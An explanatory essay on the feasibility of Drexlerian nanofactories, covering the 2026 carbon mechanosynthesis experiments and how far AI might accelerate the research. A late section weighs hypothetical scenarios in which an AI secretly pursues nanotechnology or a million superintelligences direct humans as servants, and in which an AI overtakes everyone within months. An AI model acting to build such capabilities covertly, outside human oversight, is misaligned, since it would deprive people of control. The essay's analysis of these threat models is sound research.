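Two national academies looked at the question briefly in the 2000s, and Open Philanthropy has summarized their findings. In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reported that it had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that such machines could exist, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies wanted to develop them. But only two pages of its report dealt with the subject. They relied on the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and the opinion of the chemist George Whitesides, and they seem to be about the roaming assemblers of 1986 rather than the later factory.

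At the request of Congress, the US National Academies examined the question in four pages of a 2006 report. Their committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them, because the speeds, error rates, efficiencies and range of reactions that such systems might eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee thought Drexler's work was hard to judge because it was neither ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, nor ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

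The American review gives little support to either side, though both have quoted it. The committee found no error in four pages, which is not enough to show that a technical book of several hundred pages is correct. The committee also could not predict how well such machines would perform, but they might still work.

Open Philanthropy's 2015 review relied mainly on interviews with five people: Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone. They generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, though Moriarty thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. None of them suggested that the Drexler–Smalley exchange had settled the question, and Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. Drexler and Phoenix thought that with enough money and an agreed route, a dangerously powerful form of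 the technology might arrive within a decade. The other three expected it to take longer.

Five people is a small sample, and two of them had spent much of their careers promoting the idea. The agreement of Jones and Moriarty is stronger evidence, since both were critics. But "some form" could mean something much less capable than a box that doubles its own mass in three hours, and Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not fully know which features each person thought realistic.

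### Are proteins weak?

Yudkowsky has a simpler argument that machines could outdo cells. For more than fifteen years he has said that proteins are weak because van der Waals forces, the faint attractions between neighbouring molecules, hold them together. He compares these forces to static cling. Diamond has covalent bonds throughout, in which atoms share electrons, and these are often a hundred or more times as strong. Machines held together by covalent bonds instead of van der Waals forces should therefore be much tougher than anything alive.

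In 2023 titotal objected that this misdescribes proteins. Every link in a protein's chain of amino acids is covalent, and several weaker forces hold the folds in place. Hydrogen bonds provide much of this holding force. Their strength is very roughly 10 kilojoules per mole, compared with hundreds for a covalent bond and at most a few for van der Waals forces. Some proteins also have covalent links between their folds.

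An organic chemist who checked titotal's essay broadly agreed with it, but thought that counting the types of bond missed the point. Many weak bonds side by side can be stronger than one covalent bond. A single long strand pulled from a fibre of collagen, the protein in tendons, would snap before it slid free. The body's load-bearing proteins have covalent chains running along their whole length. Weak bonds also let an enzyme change shape to grip a molecule and then release it. The chemist added that cells can recycle a broken protein by using water to split the covalent links between its amino acids, whereas broken diamondoid would have to be taken apart atom by atom.

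Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant that proteins contain no covalent bonds. He argued that a structure fails at its weakest point, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He added that evolution favours loosely held proteins because it proceeds in small steps, and a slightly altered loose protein often still works, whereas fewer small changes to a tightly bonded design leave it working. He conceded that the comparison fails for bone, whose mineral crystals have strong bonds, and which is weaker than diamond mainly because of faults and irregularities in its structure.

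Yudkowsky's wording was wrong, and his more careful version is partly right. Heat or harsh solvents can unfold a protein while leaving its covalent chain intact, and a machine with covalent bonds throughout could work where proteins fail. The advantage in strength is less clear. Ordinary diamond is very hard but brittle, and bone resists cracking at least as well. More importantly, a bacterium's success depends on how well it feeds, copies itself and survives its enemies. A tougher shell would help it survive its enemies, but might not help it feed or copy itself.

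### Three claims that people confuse

Much of the argument over nanotechnology runs together three claims about what physics allows, and the evidence for them is very different.

The easiest claim to believe is that some self-copying machine, of whatever material, could be better than bacteria. Evolution has tried only a small fraction of the possible designs, and even titotal, who thinks a self-copying diamondoid factory very unlikely, accepts this much. Smalley's chemical objections do not count against it, since he allowed that a water-based machine might work, though with "a long list of vulnerabilities and limitations". Jones told GiveWell that atomically precise manufacturing was unlikely to outperform organisms at their own tasks, which leaves room for machines that do something else. But "better" could mean copying itself 5% faster in a warm broth. A catastrophe needs a much larger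 margin, and the claim does not establish how large the margin could be.

A general nanofactory, by contrast, would not have to compete with bacteria, because it could run indoors on purified chemicals and mains electricity. But it would have to make a wide range of large products, including its own parts. Those parts need not be diamond. They could be silica or some other ceramic, or a mixture of materials made in different ways, so an unstable diamond gear would not rule the factory out. However, Drexler's performance figures are based on very stiff parts. Anyone who switches to a softer material to avoid Jones's objections has to redo the jitter calculation, and the result may be unfavourable.

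The claim that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible has drawn the most detailed supporting calculations and objections. If it is true, a general nanofactory is possible, but if it is false, one made of something else might still work.

None of these claims is enough to show that the "diamondoid bacteria" of *AGI Ruin* are possible. A factory on a bench can have its feedstock purified elsewhere, and a technician can replace a part that fails. A free-living machine a few micrometres across would have to take carbon dioxide from ordinary air while keeping water and oxygen away from its working parts. It would struggle to correct mistakes, because carbon is very hard to remove from diamond at ordinary temperatures. Each time it copied itself, it would also have to get the copy out through its own sealed wall.

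## What has been built so far

Nobody has built a nanofactory, an assembler, or even a gear of the kind *Nanosystems* describes. But researchers on the hard route can place pairs of carbon atoms where they want them on a silicon surface, with a success rate above 90%. They reached that point in 2026, after decades in which most work on mechanosynthesis was calculation.

### From xenon to diamond

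The main instrument is the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). When the operator applies a voltage, electrons cross the gap between the microscope's sharp metal tip and the surface. The current falls steeply as the gap widens, so scanning the tip back and forth and recording the current produces an image of individual atoms. In 1990, Eigler and Schweizer spelled out "IBM" by using an STM tip to slide xenon atoms across nickel.

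Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the atoms only rested on the nickel. As Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) recount in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, researchers soon learned to break strong bonds as well. They used electrons from the tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off a hydrogen-coated silicon surface, then let in a gas whose molecules stuck only to the bare spots. People have made single-atom transistors this way. But the gas molecules arrive at random angles, and so far the method is precise to the atom for only a few elements, such as phosphorus and arsenic.

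Mechanosynthesis uses force instead of voltage to drive the reaction. In 2003 a team moved selected silicon atoms by force alone. Progress after that was slow, and only a handful of relevant experiments had appeared when Rintamaki reviewed the subject in 2024. Rintamaki's first goal was to repeat an old experiment in which researchers removed and deposited single silicon atoms at 78 K (about −195°C).

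Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had meanwhile informally started the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2000. By 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions, nearly all of them theorists. Its budget was small, and it valued the time and equipment that members donated at about $200,000 a year up to 2007. Its most substantial product was a computer study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools that could, in theory, build diamond, graphene and more of the same tools.

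The calculations also turned up problems. titotal describes an earlier paper about a tool that would use germanium atoms to hold a pair of carbon atoms and place them on diamond. Two of these tools would fuse if their tips met, and a tip that touched the side of another tool would tear off the other tool's hydrogen. When the simulated tool pulled away from the diamond, the carbon came away with it four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool released the carbon every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

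Philip Moriarty, who ran the Collaboration's only experimental team, began as a critic. In a 2004 debate he called even the most basic reaction in the scheme "practically near-impossible". He said he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. In 2008 a British research council gave him £1.53 million over five years to test the reactions. In a press release, the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) called these tests the first diamond mechanosynthesis experiments.

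After ten months the team had a few blurry images of diamond and gave up on it. Moriarty told titotal that the tip caused much of the trouble. On silicon, an operator can repair a damaged tip on the spot, with voltage pulses or by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon only needs to be heated to about 1,200°C and cooled.

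The team moved to silicon, where it flipped pairs of surface atoms back and forth. It also found a way to image the tip itself. In Foresight Institute's *2013 conference video mechanical atom manipulation*, Moriarty described sticking a football-shaped carbon molecule to the tip and passing it over a single atom protruding from the surface. Because the atom was sharper than the tip, the image showed the five carbon atoms at the molecule's end instead of the surface.

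### Inverted-mode microscopy

CBN Nano Technologies, the Ottawa company behind the 2026 results, grew out of the same circle. Damian Allis, who manages its modelling group, writes in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post on his blog Somewhereville, that he joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 and that it became CBN Nano after the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main papers, and the Canadian government has partly funded the work.

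An ordinary STM tip is a poor tool for chemistry because the operator seldom knows which atoms are at the end. CBN Nano addressed this by making Moriarty's reversed image the normal way of working. In inverted-mode STM, a silicon chip with a pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre high replaces the sharp tip. Heating at 1,200°C for five minutes turns the top of the pyramid into a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. Tall, stiff molecules stand scattered over the silicon surface opposite. As the chip passes over one of them, current runs through the top of the molecule and produces an image of the terrace. The molecules are used both to image the terrace and to modify it.

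The body of each molecule is adamantane, with a germanium atom in place of one of its ten carbons. Three legs fix it to the silicon. Its head is a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine cap that stops the pair from reacting too early. Chemists can vary these parts, and Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes a related molecule that carries a single carbon atom with two hydrogens instead.

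Barrera and colleagues first used the method to remove hydrogen. Without its iodine cap, the head attracts hydrogen strongly, but at a distance an energy barrier blocks the transfer, and at 4 K (about −269°C) there is almost no heat to help a hydrogen atom over it. Moving the chip closer shrinks the barrier until it disappears. The tool removed the chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, with no voltage across the gap.

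### Placing carbon two atoms at a time

Taking atoms away is only half of building. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecule to add carbon, also at 4 K. One transfer goes like this:

1. The operator chooses a spot on the chip's hydrogen-coated terrace and uses voltage pulses to knock off two hydrogen atoms, one on each side of a groove. This leaves two silicon atoms with a free bond each.
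2. Away from that spot, the operator raises the voltage to strip the iodine from a tool.
3. The operator lines up the tool with the midpoint between the free bonds, sets the voltage to zero and switches off the automatic height control.
4. The chip moves towards the tool and back, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt. The operator takes an image after every attempt to see whether anything has changed.
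5. Once the gap is small enough, the carbon pair bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the chip withdraws, the bond between the carbon and the tool's germanium breaks.
6. The loose end of the pair tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom. The operator moves the chip to a fresh tool and takes a clear picture of the result.

The microscope shows the surface only before and after a transfer, so researchers use simulations to work out which bonds form and break in between.

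Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection was about whether the tool would let go of what it carried. In the experiments, the tool nearly always released the carbon, which stayed on the chip, even though the carbon's calculated bond to the tool (5.20 electronvolts) is slightly stronger than its bond to the chip (5.14). Nobody could have predicted the release from those bond strengths.

The team repeated the transfer to put two carbon pairs side by side, then added another pair on top of each to make two four-carbon chains.

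| Starting point | Intended result | Successes | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two free bonds | One carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% (89–96%) |
| One pair, with two free bonds beside it | Two pairs side by side | 71 of 73 | 97% (91–99%) |
| Two pairs | One pair extended to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% (81–97%) |
| One chain beside one pair | Two chains side by side | 27 of 32 | 84% (68–93%) |

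Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without a mistake. In nine of the 24 failures, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surrounding surface instead of leaving its carbon. The last step also failed more than once in a way the other steps did not, perhaps because the new carbon bonded to the finished chain beside it. The sample is small, but this sort of crowding would be a worry in a larger structure, where nearly every new atom has finished neighbours.

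The team's biggest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms in nine pairs. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K.

Evidence that the marks in the images are carbon pairs comes from their match with simulated images and from a second method that produces the same marks. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) used electrons to strip the hydrogen from acetylene, a gas whose molecules contain two carbon and two hydrogen atoms. What remained on the silicon looked like the product of the mechanical transfers. This is good evidence because the two methods would go wrong in different ways, though the same company did both.

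### The same tool on bare silicon

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, shows how much the results depend on the surface. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on silicon without its hydrogen coating. The carbon stayed on the surface in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. In many of the other attempts, the tool kept its carbon and also pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. When the carbon did stay, it could settle in any of three positions. Because the results were so unpredictable, the team could aim for a particular structure only if it took about five steps or fewer.

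The team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the head more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 K and 100 of 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The redesign made an unreliable tool very reliable, which supports the proponents' view that good design can make reactions dependable, though 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. Attempts also sometimes dislodged a second silicon atom, which stayed loose on the surface. The operator could pick it up with another tool, a first simple case of error correction. The longest sequence removed about ten atoms in an L shape.

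Everyone who wrote the companion paper works or has worked for CBN Nano, which has filed patents and hopes to sell the technology. The company treats the underlying data as proprietary, although academics can request them. This will make the work harder for outside laboratories to check than most research of this kind.

### Which doubts the results answer

In 2023 titotal called diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and wrote that placing even one pair of carbon atoms on a surface had proved too hard. Moriarty said the same year that routinely picking up an atom and putting it down was much more complicated than sliding one along. The results in the 2026 papers make both judgements out of date for silicon. titotal had also called the Collaboration's tool calculations useless for building a nanofactory until imaging improved. But CBN Nano's tool looks much like the old designs, with a germanium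 atom in a diamond-like cage holding a pair of carbon atoms, so the theory seems to have been useful.

Other doubts from 2023 still stand. Nobody has done this on diamond, which Moriarty's team tried without success. His remark that probes had yet to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure is now debatable, since the four-carbon chains were built by adding carbon on top of carbon. But these chains are short and fixed to the surface at both ends, so they are still far from a solid part.

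Low temperatures also matter. By the formula for thermal jitter, a tool at 4 K shakes less than an eighth as much as at room temperature, though quantum motion, which cooling cannot remove, makes the real improvement smaller. Cold also keeps loose atoms from drifting away. The silicon removals at 77 K are encouraging, but the carbon transfers all took place at 4 K, and a factory full of motors would give off heat.

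Each tool also works only once, so the operator moves to a fresh molecule for the next transfer. The molecules lie wherever they landed. The iodine caps and the wide spacing keep the tools from reacting with each other, which was one of titotal's worries, but a factory would have to pack its tools closely and reload them millions of times.

Smalley expected only a very short list of reactions to work reliably. The list is still short, though it now includes removing hydrogen from silicon, adding carbon to silicon, adding carbon to carbon, and removing silicon from a crystal. In an interview reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Moriarty said that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis. But Moriarty had also never understood why proponents expected to extend their schemes to nearly every element, and four reactions involving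 three elements do not justify that expectation.

Allis goes further and says the 2026 work resolves the long debate over feasibility. It settles whether a machine can build with carbon by pushing molecules together, but not the much larger question of whether a machine could build a copy of itself this way.

### From nine steps to millions

If each step works 93% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that n steps in a row all work is 0.93ⁿ. This is 52% for nine steps, which are enough for the X pattern, and about 1 in 1,400 for a hundred.

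Suppose someone used the method to build an assembler of 70 million atoms, placing two atoms per step at one step a minute. Both the size and the speed are assumptions. The job would take 35 million steps, or about 67 years without a break. Even the robot arm in *Nanosystems*, at about four million atoms, would take nearly four years. One step a minute is probably faster than the method now allows, because the operator takes many images during each transfer. Drexler's factory would need devices about 60 million times as fast as the assumed rate.

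An error rate of 7% would be tolerable if the builder could spot and undo every mistake. Repeating the failed steps would lengthen the build from 67 years to about 72, plus the time spent on repairs. Without such correction, that error rate would leave about 2.5 million mistakes in the assembler, and an even chance of a perfect one would require an error rate of about one in 50 million.

Even if the builder could fix 99% of mistakes, one step in about 1,400 would still leave a permanent flaw, and the chance of a flawless product would fall below half after about a thousand steps. CBN Nano can already detect mistakes by taking a picture after each attempt, but its ability to repair them is much more limited. It can pick up loose silicon atoms. MacLean and colleagues also found that electrons can shift a carbon pair from one position to another, and they suggest that this might eventually help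 to correct misplaced pairs.

Another option is to build small blocks, throw away the bad ones and join the rest. Blocks of nine steps would waste about half the work. With blocks of a hundred steps, the builder would throw away more than a thousand for each good one, so this option also depends on better yields or repair. The builder would then have to join the blocks with atomic precision, which none of these experiments attempted.

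Working in parallel would help most with time. A thousand probes sharing the job equally could finish in 24 days, and a million in 35 minutes. But each probe would need its own clean terrace, its own supply of tools and its own alignment to within a fraction of an atom's width. Some methods already act on many molecules at once. MacLean and colleagues could strip hydrogen from molecules across a patch at least 20 nanometres wide, but the molecules lay where they had landed, so the method did not control their position. Automation could relieve the operator of much of the routine work, but it would not by itself increase the number of probes. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

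### A record of missed dates

Proponents have usually expected all this much sooner. In 1999 Yudkowsky forecast molecular nanotechnology by 2010, while Drexler had been giving a rough date of 2015. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2003) predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have diamond mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and mass parallel assembly by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its website, updated in December 2026, still says that complex medical nanorobots may be possible "by the 2020s".

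Some of these forecasts came with conditions. The Collaboration based its schedule on ideal funding, which it put at $1 million to $5 million a year, but it never had that much. Drexler and Chris Phoenix's 2015 estimate of a decade also depended on enough money and an agreed route. Optimism extended beyond enthusiasts. In 2006, Mihail Roco, who helped to design the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, expected networks of molecular devices to start emerging after 2015–2020.

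The missed dates are a good reason to distrust the next date a proponent offers, but they are weak evidence about whether the machines are possible. The sceptics' forecasts are not much better tested. In 2023 titotal guessed that nanofactories, if they ever came, would take at least 60 years at the pace of research then. Less than three years later a company had done on silicon what had seemed too hard, although no one had yet reached the Collaboration's own first milestone, controlled mechanosynthesis on diamond.

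## How much AI could speed up the work

titotal's guess of at least 60 years assumed that research would continue at the pace of 2023. AI could change that pace, though not equally for every part of the work. Someone has to think of a design, calculate whether it ought to work, test it in a laboratory and then build it. The thinking and calculating happen on computers, where more chips and better programs can speed them up enormously. The testing and building happen in the physical world, where chemicals react at their own speed and parts take days to arrive.

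### Ideas

Ideas are probably the easiest thing for an AI to supply, but their value depends on how hard it is to tell the good ones from the bad. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed answer with almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Mechanosynthesis is more like biomedicine. An AI might propose a million tool designs in an afternoon, but someone would still have to find out which ones release the carbon they carry.

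Good ideas can also save laboratory time. Philip Moriarty's team lost ten months working on diamond before it switched to silicon. titotal suggested that faster programs might have given the theorists time to study silicon as well, and so to produce results the experimenters could use. CBN Nano's later success with silicon makes this more plausible. An AI that had read everything about both surfaces might have recommended silicon from the start.

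### Simulation

Physicists have known the equations that govern electrons since the 1920s, but solving them exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest molecules. Each electron's behaviour depends on where all the others are, so an exact solution needs a value for every possible arrangement of the electrons. Even on a very coarse grid, with ten positions along each of the three dimensions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and N electrons have 1,000^N arrangements. That is a million arrangements for helium, which has two electrons, and 10^30 for water, which has ten. For adamantane, the small carbon cage on which CBN Nano based its tool, it is 10^228, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80.

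Chemists therefore use approximations. One of the most accurate in common use needs about 128 times as much computing for a molecule twice the size. Density functional theory, the usual choice for larger systems, needs about eight times as much, because it tracks the overall density of electrons instead of every arrangement. It is less reliable, because nobody knows the exact formula that converts density into energy. titotal, whose research uses such simulations, says good ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and doubts that theory will ever make experiments unnecessary.

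Useful predictions are possible even for problems that scale badly. No known method efficiently solves the most general mathematical form of protein folding either, yet AlphaFold predicts the structures of natural proteins well. It learned their regularities from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades. The comparable data for mechanosynthesis are a few hundred carbon transfers and silicon removals, nearly all from one company.

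An AI could learn from calculations instead. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model trained on many quantum calculations to predict the forces on each atom from the positions of its neighbours. The computation needed typically grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes "universal" versions that cover many elements and often need very little extra data for a new material.

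These models have also become very fast. *ILMlip* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) reports potentials that run up to about a thousand times faster than a leading earlier model. For copper, the new potentials take about 50 billionths of a second per atom for each simulation step, which usually covers about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). If that speed held for other materials, one GPU could simulate a reaction among 1,000 atoms for 10,000 steps in half a second. The four-million-atom arm from *Nanosystems* should complete one operation in a microsecond, and simulating that operation would take the same GPU more than six years. An AI could therefore screen huge numbers of individual reactions, but it would have to use cruder models for whole machines, as Drexler did.

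The forces also have to be accurate, and a potential reproduces the errors in the calculations it was trained on. Creed and colleagues report that potentials trained mostly on atoms near their resting positions predict that materials are softer than they really are, especially when distorted. Adding distorted structures to the training data can correct this. Many potentials also ignore distant atoms, whose influence matters most at surfaces and interfaces. Mechanosynthesis raises both problems because it stretches bonds between two surfaces until they break.

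At room temperature, an error of even 0.1 electronvolts in the calculated energy barrier to a reaction changes its predicted rate by a factor of about 48. A side reaction predicted to spoil one operation in a trillion might then spoil one in 20 billion. In CBN Nano's experiments, the calculated energies of the carbon's bonds to the tool and to the chip differed by only 0.06 electronvolts. An AI would find many promising reactions through simulation alone, but it would still have reason to test any that it would repeat trillions of times.

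### Protein design and the soft route

Drexler's 1981 proposal depended on people learning to design proteins, which proved so difficult that the soft route barely advanced for decades. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AlphaFold and later AI design programs have removed this obstacle.

For the shapes of proteins, the claim is largely correct. Many of the new programs start from a random cloud of protein building blocks and rearrange it step by step into a structure that does what the designer asked. One product of protein design, a COVID-19 vaccine that uses designed particles, has already won approval. Progress is less even on the other things that the soft route would need:

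| What the soft route needs | What designers had made by 2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that fold as planned | A very wide variety of new shapes | Very little |
| Larger structures | Cages up to 100 nanometres across, fibres, sheets and crystals | Frames stiff enough to hold a tool steady to a fraction of an atom's width |
| Moving parts | Rotors that assemble themselves around axles; hinges that switch between two positions | Designed machines that run through a cycle on chemical fuel |
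| Tools that make and break bonds | Enzymes for several reactions, mostly ones with low energy barriers | Enzymes for difficult reactions, especially those unknown in nature |
| Harder materials | Proteins that guide the growth of calcium carbonate and zinc oxide | Control over where each atom goes |

The last two rows matter most for APM because they concern the step from protein to something stiffer. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* (2025) introduced a program that models every atom and can design a protein around a molecule that is not a protein. Designers would need this ability to build a protein machine that holds a reactive molecule in place. But *General Multimodal Protein Design Enables DNA-Encoding of Chemistry* (2026), which presents another such program, calls the design of enzymes for reactions new to nature "largely unrealized".

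Many designed enzymes also fail once they are made. Programs can produce hundreds of thousands of candidates, but a laboratory may have room to test only one or two hundred, so designers use computed scores to choose. Zhang, Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Do in-silico metrics filter designed enzymes for catalysis?*, examined 192 designs that had passed this kind of selection. Of these, 171 came out as soluble protein, but only 16 have a reported measurement of catalytic efficiency. The lack of a reported value for the other 176 does not prove that they are inactive. In a more recent campaign with RFdiffusion3, 18% of 190 designs were enzymes that could repeat their reaction, compared with 1–2% in earlier campaigns.

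The scores are part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested 33 of them and found none that captured every aspect of catalysis. Given one active and one inactive design from the group of 192, the best score would identify the active one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On natural enzymes the same score was right 61% of the time, which is no better than the best of 33 scores would do by chance.

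Even an 18% success rate is low for a machine with several new parts. If it needs ten, each as difficult as those enzymes, and the designer makes one version of each, the chance that all ten work is about 1 in 28 million. In Yudkowsky's 2008 sketch, the AI has time for only two rounds of orders, so it would need to predict catalysis far better than today's programs do, or order many versions of every part. A superintelligence might well predict it better, since the success rate has already risen about tenfold between campaigns.

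Drexler warns that the chain of developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices after protein engineering, and predicts that design will again be the bottleneck. If that is right, AI could greatly shorten the whole chain, but the enzyme results suggest that testing will be a bottleneck too. Drexler also now considers advanced nanotechnology less important than it might seem, because more ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects.

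Muireall, a commenter on titotal's essay, pointed out a difficulty with stopping partway along the chain. Machines made of softer materials would be much less stiff, and so less predictable. Their parts would drift into place, steps would sometimes fail at random, and the machines would need other machinery for repair and recycling. They would resemble living cells, and might be no easier to design than stiff machines.

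### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixes, bakes and X-rays powders around the clock. It gets through rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). But the robots cannot always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student may have to wake up and fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras. The results also need checking. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported dozens of new materials in *Nature*, which later published a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

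AI has begun to do more of the reasoning between experiments. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a robot scientist called Eve uses language models and automated reasoning to find questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and assess the results. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that Eve needs little human intervention.

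In 2023 titotal joked that no AI could work out that a careless labmate had been contaminating the samples. AI has since become better at diagnosing problems with experiments. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that ran a chemical-analysis instrument within limits set by people. The agent noticed when experiments had failed, and organic chemists agreed with its explanations.

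Most self-driving laboratories can do only the kinds of experiment their builders planned for, and specialists may need a long time to add a new one. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, gave that job to AI agents. Their system takes a scientific goal and photographs of a laboratory, builds a virtual copy of the room, practises there, then refines its movements on the real robots. In its main physical test, it made quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals. The system wrote and ran 236 commands for a robot that filled the 96 small wells of a plate with chemicals. A robot arm then moved the plate through 19 stages of handling and sealing, and an instrument monitored the crystals' growth for eight hours. People supplied the starting information and approved the plan.

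The system's designers intend it to start from an empty room, but this experiment used instruments the laboratory already had. The work with several robots and linked workstations took place in simulation. Bai and colleagues' project page still lists as future work a test of whether reusing the robots' skills saves engineering effort.

AI agents have also started to build electronic equipment. *JARVIS* (2026) describes an agent that designs, assembles and tests circuit boards on unmodified machines, after rehearsing its programs on a virtual copy of the bench. Equipment for mechanosynthesis would be much harder to build. A mechanosynthesis tool has to be about ten million times more precise than the arm in the quantum-dot experiment, which had to place a plate to within about a millimetre. A microscope can provide that precision, but the robots would still have to prepare atomically clean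 surfaces and load them into a very cold vacuum chamber.

Guo, Di and colleagues expect people to remain central to choosing problems and judging results (*Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey of the field from December 2026). Their view is partly about who ought to be accountable for research, and it is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would need people for.

### A million superintelligences

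titotal argues that an AI secretly trying to build nanotechnology would face a dilemma. If it relied on people in a laboratory, the work would go at human speed and take more than a few years. If it tried to do without them, it would first need a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build, probably also over more than a few years.

Daniel Kokotajlo considered a different situation, in which a million superintelligences work with "an obedient human nation of servants". He did not assume they would work in secret, and conceded that secrecy would make the job significantly harder. The people would only do the manual work, so he saw no reason for the project to go at the usual human pace. He thought building the automated laboratory might take less than a year, or perhaps a couple of years.

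Kokotajlo and titotal agreed that if such machines are possible at all, a galaxy full of superintelligences could almost certainly build one in a million years. They disagreed about how much insight, computing and experiment the job would take. Kokotajlo argued that nobody knows this to within many powers of ten, and that a million superintelligences could do far more than humanity has done so far, so he gave them about a 50% chance of doing enough, while titotal thought they would probably fail.

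Some invented numbers show how Kokotajlo's argument works. Suppose the job needs at least as much effort as people have made so far and at most ten billion times as much, with the true figure equally likely to fall in each of the ten tenfold steps in that range. If superintelligences could make 100,000 times as much effort as people have, they would cover five of the ten steps and have a 50% chance of success. But this treats all effort as interchangeable. If more experiments are needed, and superintelligences could do only 100 times as many as people have, they would cover two steps and the chance would fall to 20%.

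Developments since 2023 have weakened the second half of titotal's dilemma. *Self-Building Labs* suggests that an AI could do much of the specialist work of automating a laboratory, at least with instruments that already exist. The first half holds up better. People following an AI's precise instructions would waste less time than researchers who have to work out what to do next, but they could not make a chamber cool or a crystal grow any faster.

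titotal also doubted that the situation would arise. Superintelligences would probably have different goals, and some might betray the others. Kokotajlo expected a million of them to exist by 2030, whereas titotal cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. These doubts bear on whether such an alliance will ever form and when, but they do not tell us what it could build.

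### Why experiments limit the speed-up

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the problem with a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours travelling to the shop and back on horseback, and an hour choosing food. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast.

In general, if a share s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

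1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose experiments take 30% of the time needed to develop APM, and AI does everything else a thousand times as fast. The job then takes 0.3 + 0.7/1,000 = 0.3007 of its original time, so it goes about 3.3 times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would do hardly any better. The table shows the effect on a project that would otherwise take 60 years, both in this case and if the AI also improved the experiments.

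| What happens to the experiments | Speed-up of the whole project | Time for a 60-year project |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.3 times | 18 years |
| The AI needs half as many | 6.6 times | 9 years |
| It needs half as many and runs ten at once | 64 times | 11 months |
| Each one goes 100 times as fast | 270 times | 81 days |

Nobody has measured what share of the work on APM would stay at its old speed, and 30% may be too low, particularly because construction is slow as well. If the share were 70%, the project would go only 1.4 times as fast and take 42 years. A government that wanted new weapons might still welcome a programme that took 18 years instead of 60. But Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, in which an AI overtakes everyone else within months, would need large improvements in the experiments themselves.

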